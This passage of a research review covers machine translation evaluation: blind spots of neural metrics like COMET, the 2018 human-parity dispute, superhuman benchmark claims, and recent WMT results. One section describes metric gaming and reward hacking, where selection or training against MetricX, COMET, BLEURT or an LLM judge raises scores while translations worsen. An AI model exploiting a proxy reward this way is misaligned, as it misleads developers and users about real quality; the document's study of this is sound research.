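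An obvious explanation is that COMET's training data contained too few errors in numbers and names. Amrhein and Sennrich added about 61,000 examples with altered numbers and names to the original 640,000 and lowered their ratings. With the largest penalty, COMET became more sensitive to numbers than to nouns on average, and its scores still agreed with human ratings as well as before. But it remained less sensitive to a single substituted digit. MBR with the retrained metric selected fewer wrong numbers than with the original, but still did worse than with BLEU.

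The study covers one metric and one language pair, and Amrhein and Sennrich don't claim to have found all of COMET's weaknesses. Other metrics may have quite different blind spots. Researchers can also look for blind spots with challenge sets, which contain errors chosen in advance, but MBR can reveal errors that nobody thought to include.

### Higher scores and human ratings

Amrhein and Sennrich warned that developers who optimise for a metric may be optimising for its blind spots. Exploiting these blind spots, known as metric gaming, raises a score without a matching gain in quality, and it can happen unintentionally. The same problem in reinforcement learning is called reward hacking, which *RIVAL* (2025), a paper on training translation models, describes as optimising "the proxy rather than the true task goal".

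Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested for metric gaming in an LLM, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. They drew 128 translations of each sentence and used different neural metrics to choose among them. Human raters then marked errors in 400 passages for each of six language pairs. The baseline was greedy decoding, which is equivalent to beam search with a beam size of 1.

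Selection with a single metric generally did not improve human ratings, and in four cases it was significantly worse than greedy decoding. Yet selection with MetricX, a neural metric from Google, cut the average MetricX error score from 1.58 to 0.66 and raised the score from XCOMET-XXL, a different neural metric, from 82.3 to 85.5. Testing with a second metric was therefore not enough to reveal the problem.

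In one Chinese example, a seller says an order hasn't gone out yet and can ship in the afternoon. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both selected the same translation, which says the item isn't in stock. Selecting translations with a single metric reduced accuracy in most language pairs, though fluency generally improved in the high-resource languages. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that MetricX may favour fluent hallucinations that occur in many samples, because it compares the samples only with each other, not with the source.

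But optimising for metrics can also improve quality. In earlier studies, human raters preferred MBR output to greedy output. Kovacs and colleagues suspect that those gains came mainly from fluency and style, where newer LLMs have less room to improve. In their own experiment, they ranked the samples separately with each of several metrics and chose the sample with the best average rank. Human raters found the chosen translations significantly better than greedy output, and one combination of metrics had the best ratings in five of the six language pairs. Combining metrics probably helps because they make different errors, so a bad translation that one metric overrates often ranks poorly on the others. Only one person rated each translation, so the exact scores are somewhat uncertain.

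Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, found similar distortions with Tower-v2, a translation LLM. From English into Chinese, MBR with COMET raised the COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4 but lowered chrF from 43.2 to 39.8. About a third of the translations caused most of the disagreement. COMET scores were distorted in the same way relative to human ratings on a separate test set.

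LLMs that grade other models' output had this problem too. When Prometheus 2, an LLM built for grading, selected Chinese-to-English translations, the average grade it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, but the COMET score fell from 81.6 to 80.8. This is probably the evidence most relevant to chatbots, because their developers often use LLMs to judge answers.

Using a metric only to select training data may be less risky than using it to pick each output. Pombal and colleagues trained a small LLM on 80,000 translation examples that a metric had selected from 10 million. Selection with CometKiwi, which scores translations without a reference, gave a BLEU score of 26.2, compared with 21.7 for random selection, and every other metric also improved. The risk is greater when the metric is itself the training target. Pombal and colleagues cite work by Yan and colleagues in which models optimised for the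 neural metric BLEURT produced absurd translations with high scores.

Like COMET, the reward models that score a chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning are usually language models trained further on human judgements. Kovacs and colleagues expect that similar problems may affect reward models, but they didn't test this. If a reward model gives as little weight to a wrong digit as COMET did, training could make answers more pleasing without making their figures more accurate.

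Researchers have begun to take precautions against gamed metrics. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) uses one metric to select translations and five others to evaluate them, and adds a human evaluation for English to Japanese. One of the five, XCOMET, belongs to the same family as the selecting metric, so it may share some of its biases. Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust. It learns to predict a metric's score from several other metrics, using translations that the metric didn't help to produce. In most of the language pairs tested, the corrected scores matched human rankings better than existing metrics did.

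*Mending the Holes* (2026) addresses reward hacking during reinforcement learning for multilingual translation. Its method, WALAR, improved the LLM TranslateGemma's MetricX-based score for translation out of English from −8.98 to −6.76, where zero is perfect. This is a large gain, but given the Gemini experiment, a better MetricX score alone is weak evidence of better translations.

WMT, an annual conference that runs a large translation competition, has responded by relying more on human evaluation. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that their automatic ranking might favour systems that use MBR or similar selection, and said a human evaluation would replace it. For its next competition, WMT (2026) planned to have people evaluate every system except obvious outliers, instead of using automatic scores to drop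 the weakest.

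## Evaluation studies: human parity claims and tests of what scores miss

Human ratings avoid the problem of gamed metrics, but they depend on who the raters are and how much of the text they see. The best-known dispute about this began in March 2018, when Microsoft researchers announced that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defines human parity as having no statistically significant difference between the quality scores of a system's translations on a test set and those of human translations of the same texts.

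Bilingual crowd workers saw a Chinese sentence with one translation and moved a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. Hassan and colleagues mixed in deliberately damaged translations to catch inattentive workers. They also converted each score into standard deviations above or below that worker's average, since some people rate more strictly than others. With at least 1,827 scores for each, the best system averaged 0.237 and a new professional translation averaged 0.220, a difference that was not significant.

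Two other human translations of the same articles scored lower. One, made by correcting Google Translate output, averaged 0.141. The other, WMT's own reference translation, averaged −0.115. The Microsoft system scored significantly higher than both, so the result depended on which human translation it was compared with. Hassan and colleagues based their parity claim on the highest-scoring of the three. They also wrote that parity did not mean error-free translation, and that the result might not hold for other languages or subjects.

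### Sentences and whole documents

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, suspected that the raters had seen too little of each text. They recruited professional translators to compare the professional translation with the best system's output, both from Microsoft's published data. Without knowing which was which, the translators chose the better version or declared a tie. Some judged adequacy against the Chinese source, and others judged fluency from the English alone. Each group rated both isolated sentences and whole articles, which averaged about eight sentences.

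| Question | Unit | Machine better | Tie | Human better | Preference for human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Sentence | 103 | 19 | 86 | Not significant (p = 0.244) |
| Adequacy | Document | 74 | 22 | 104 | Significant (p < 0.05) |
| Fluency | Sentence | 66 | 36 | 106 | Significant (p < 0.01) |
| Fluency | Document | 44 | 57 | 99 | Significant (p < 0.001) |

The p-values come from a sign test, which excludes ties and gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if raters had no preference. When judging the adequacy of single sentences, the professionals could not distinguish human from machine translation any better than Microsoft's crowd workers could. Using better raters therefore did not overturn the result by itself, but the result changed when they judged the adequacy of whole articles.

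The sentence figures come from only two raters per question and the document figures from four, because Läubli and colleagues excluded the sentence ratings of translators who had already read the full articles. But the two raters whose sentence ratings counted for adequacy showed the same shift, preferring the machine by 103 to 86 on sentences and the human by 49 to 36 on documents. The raters gave the same answer as each other only about half the time, but they weren't careless, since they caught all but six of the 168 test items in which one version had its words shuffled.

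The sentence ratings had missed inconsistencies such as those in an article about a new app. The human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while Microsoft's system called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different sentences. A rater who sees only one of these sentences may not object to the name, and cannot know that it changes. Such a rater can also miss the mistranslation of an ambiguous word that only an earlier paragraph makes clear, or a "however" that contrasts with nothing. Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately, so it could not keep its translations consistent across sentences.

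The fluency result surprised Läubli and colleagues, because fluency was considered the main strength of neural translation. They warn against concluding that the system was better at adequacy, because most of the adequacy raters were native Chinese speakers, who may have been more tolerant of English that followed the Chinese closely.

### Why a tie does not prove equality

A test can fail to find a difference because there is none, because it has too few ratings, or because it measures the wrong thing. In the sentence-level adequacy test, translators picked a winner in 189 comparisons. If translators really preferred the human version 55% of the time, a test of that size would reach significance only about a quarter of the time. To support a claim of equality, researchers must decide in advance how small a difference would be unimportant, then show that the data rule out a larger one.

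Microsoft's much larger test comes fairly close to this standard. If its scores were independent of each other, the margin of error on the difference between system and human would be only about 0.07 standard deviations. Its main weakness was that it measured only accuracy as judged by crowd workers one sentence at a time. More ratings of that kind would have made the estimate more precise, but they would not have revealed that the translation called the app by three different names.

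The test texts were another problem, because WMT had built its Chinese-English test set partly from English articles that translators had put into Chinese. For those articles, the system was translating back into the original language. Translated text tends to be simpler and closer to the language it came from. In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) found that the human translation was significantly better than the system's on articles originally written in Chinese. They had only five evaluators and one translation direction, but Läubli and colleagues had also restricted their test to Chinese originals.

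The two groups then combined their work. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation*, found that the professional translations contained significantly fewer errors than the machine's. They made five recommendations, each tied to an experiment:

- Use professional translators as raters. Non-experts found parity where professionals still saw a difference.
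- Evaluate documents instead of isolated sentences, because of the results in the table above.
- Rate fluency as well as adequacy. Raters preferred the human translation on fluency even where they found no difference in adequacy.
- Do not edit reference translations heavily for fluency. When an editor had polished the human translation, it read better but lost accuracy, and raters could no longer distinguish its accuracy from the machine's.
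- Use texts originally written in the source language. The preference for human translation disappeared when the source was itself a translation.

The fourth recommendation matters for any comparison with "human performance". A machine can match a human benchmark because the machine has improved or because the benchmark is poor.

### Superhuman scores in language understanding

Sennrich also co-wrote a paper on similar claims outside translation, *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023). The paper looked mainly at two benchmarks on which language models had overtaken the published human score: SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and SQuAD, which asks questions about Wikipedia passages.

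"What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?" found that the human scores on language-understanding benchmarks were often a weak standard for judging models. On some SuperGLUE tasks, people had answered only a small sample of the questions, while the models answered the full test. The benchmark papers often said little about who the human annotators were, how much they were paid or how well they understood the task. Some of the official answers were wrong, so people lost points for answering those questions correctly, and a model that had learned the annotators' habits could gain points for repeating their errors. Models could also exploit accidental patterns in the questions that had little to do with understanding.

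These findings show that the published scores were not enough to determine whether the models did as well as people at these tasks, not that the models did worse. Those models have long since been replaced.

### Pairs with a known error

Average scores also conceal which errors a metric can detect. Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2022), in *ACES*, built a test for this, with 68 types of accuracy error that range from changed characters to mistakes that require knowledge of the world. Each item pairs a good translation with one that contains a known error, and the metric should give the good one the higher score. If it does so in C cases and fails in D, its result is

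τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

A metric that picks the correct translation in 80% of cases scores 0.6, and one that picks at random scores about 0. The test requires no human ratings because the wrong translation in each case is already known.

Moghe, Fazla and colleagues, including Sennrich, extended the analysis in *Machine Translation Meta Evaluation through Translation Accuracy Challenge Sets* (2025), which tested around 50 metrics on 146 language pairs. Different kinds of metric failed on different errors, so no single one was safe to rely on. Most made little use of the source sentence and gave higher scores to translations that shared words with the reference, which is a serious defect in a test of faithfulness. LLMs used as judges were also unreliable.

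LLM judges have improved since then. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) reproduces results from WMT's 2026 comparison of evaluation methods, which measured how closely each method's scores followed human ratings. Gemini 3.6 Flash reached an average correlation of 0.830 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.828, compared with 0.746 for chrF and 0.736 for a 2022 version of COMET. The two LLMs worked without a reference translation. But a judge can rank most translations correctly and still overlook a wrong dosage, so these figures don't show how the new judges would do on ACES.

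In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) reversed the procedure and put errors into the reference. They kept the translation unchanged and checked whether its score fell. XCOMET-XXL and MetricX-24-XXL, two of the strongest neural metrics, usually passed. When the error was a swapped name, however, the translation scored higher against the faulty reference in 27% and 23% of cases, respectively. Swapped names also changed which system ranked higher in up to 8 of 36 pairs of translation systems. Human raters preferred the clean reference in 99.8% of comparisons.

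### Documents, prompts and differences in meaning

Sennrich's group has since extended its work on context to LLMs. LLMs can read a whole document at once, which removes the technical obstacle that Microsoft's system faced in 2018, but they sometimes leave out parts of long texts. In *Source-primed Multi-turn Conversation Helps Large Language Models Translate Documents*, Hu, Vamvas and Sennrich (2025) compared several ways of dividing the work. An LLM can translate the entire document in one answer, or translate each segment without seeing the others. In their method, it translates one segment per turn of a conversation, with the earlier segments and their translations still in view. Another version also shows it the complete source document before the first turn.

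The conversational method did better than both alternatives on several automatic metrics. It plausibly did better because the model omits less when it translates short segments, and because the earlier turns keep names and terms consistent. The method needs no extra training, and the model can reuse its stored computations from earlier turns. However, the evidence comes only from metrics, and the 2018 experiment is a reason to have human readers check any claim about whole documents.

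The wording of a test can also distort its result. Researchers often measure what an LLM knows in different languages by translating a template such as "The capital of X is Y" once and inserting names. In many languages, the name must change form to fit the sentence. Czech requires "Německa" in "the capital of Germany", but a template inserts the dictionary form "Německo". Semenov and Sennrich (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks*, took four Slavic languages from one such benchmark and replaced the templates with full-sentence translations from Google Translate and ChatGPT. The models then retrieved significantly more facts, and five further languages showed a similar pattern. Some of the models' apparent ignorance was therefore due to bad grammar in the questions.

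*SwissGov-RSD* (2025), also from the Zurich group, tests whether models can find differences in meaning between two versions of a document. It uses more than 200 Swiss government texts in English and in German, French or Italian. Human annotators marked the words whose meaning differs. These differences matter in practice. According to one of the English pages, online retailers need an intermediary in Switzerland to sell radio equipment there from mid-July 2021. A retailer who read only a version that left out this condition would have no reason to suspect the omission.

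Both LLMs and smaller specialised models did much worse on these documents than on earlier tests with single sentences or artificial differences. The task is close to checking a translation for omissions and additions, so the result is a reason for caution about using LLMs to check long texts for faithfulness. But the study predates the strongest current models, and WMT's 2026 results suggest that LLM judges have improved considerably since.

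### Where parity stands now

We can infer little about today's systems from the flaws in the 2018 test, and later evaluations that avoid most of those flaws give much stronger evidence for the machines. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report on a competition that used professional annotators, source texts in their original language and whole documents as input. The organisers also deliberately chose difficult texts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of 15 language pairs, compared with only six for the human translation.

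The same evaluation confirmed the warning about automatic rankings. The system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, yet human annotators ranked it considerably below the best systems.

Human reference translations have only recently fallen in the rankings. Kim and colleagues reviewed WMT evaluations in which expert annotators mark every error and its severity. A human translation came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. Poor references explain some of the low rankings. The Chinese-English reference of 2023 had errors in 87% of segments and finished 12th of 16. But the English-Spanish reference of 2024 had errors in only 19% of segments and still finished eighth of 15, which is hard to explain unless the machine translations were very good.

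The human translator's method also makes a difference. FACET, an LLM-based judge that the same researchers entered in WMT's 2026 competition, gave human translations made from scratch an average rank of about 13, and human corrections of machine output an average rank of 1.3. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) notes that the judge may favour polished text and that only human ratings can settle this. If the ranking is right, people still produce the best translations, but they do so by correcting machine drafts.

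A system can match human translators on average and still make frequent errors, because human translations contain errors too. The Tencent team examined 5,000 samples of real-world use and found omissions or additions in 21.2% of the output from its previous translation model. The new model reduced that share by 74%, to between 5% and 6%. The exact rates are uncertain because the team's own LLM-based judge made the assessments, but they suggest that unfaithful translation was still common in a recent system and that developers can reduce it quickly.

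*Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), which Sennrich co-authored, collects texts from volunteers that the leading systems still mistranslate. It has 3,456 examples in 109 languages. The organisers accepted an example only if at least eight of ten machine translations of it failed and the contributor's own translation passed. One example is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated "nurses" into Czech with a word for female nurses, although the men's record shows that they are men.

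Each example comes with a written rule that names the error, and an LLM checks translations against it. An LLM that misses the nurses' gender when translating might also miss it when grading, but it can easily check for the error once the rule describes it. Zouhar and colleagues contrast this with an ordinary item from WMT's 2026 test, a remark that someone was "travelling beautifully", apparently about a racehorse. A metric gave its highest score, 86.0%, to the translation that human raters liked least. The raters gave GPT-5.6 Sol's version 100% and the human translation 90%.

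The benchmark can't show how often current systems fail, since it contains only examples that most of them got wrong. Zouhar and colleagues say they did not design it to estimate the quality a typical user gets. The WMT results are better evidence of that quality, and by that measure the best LLMs now match or exceed the human reference in most language pairs tested.
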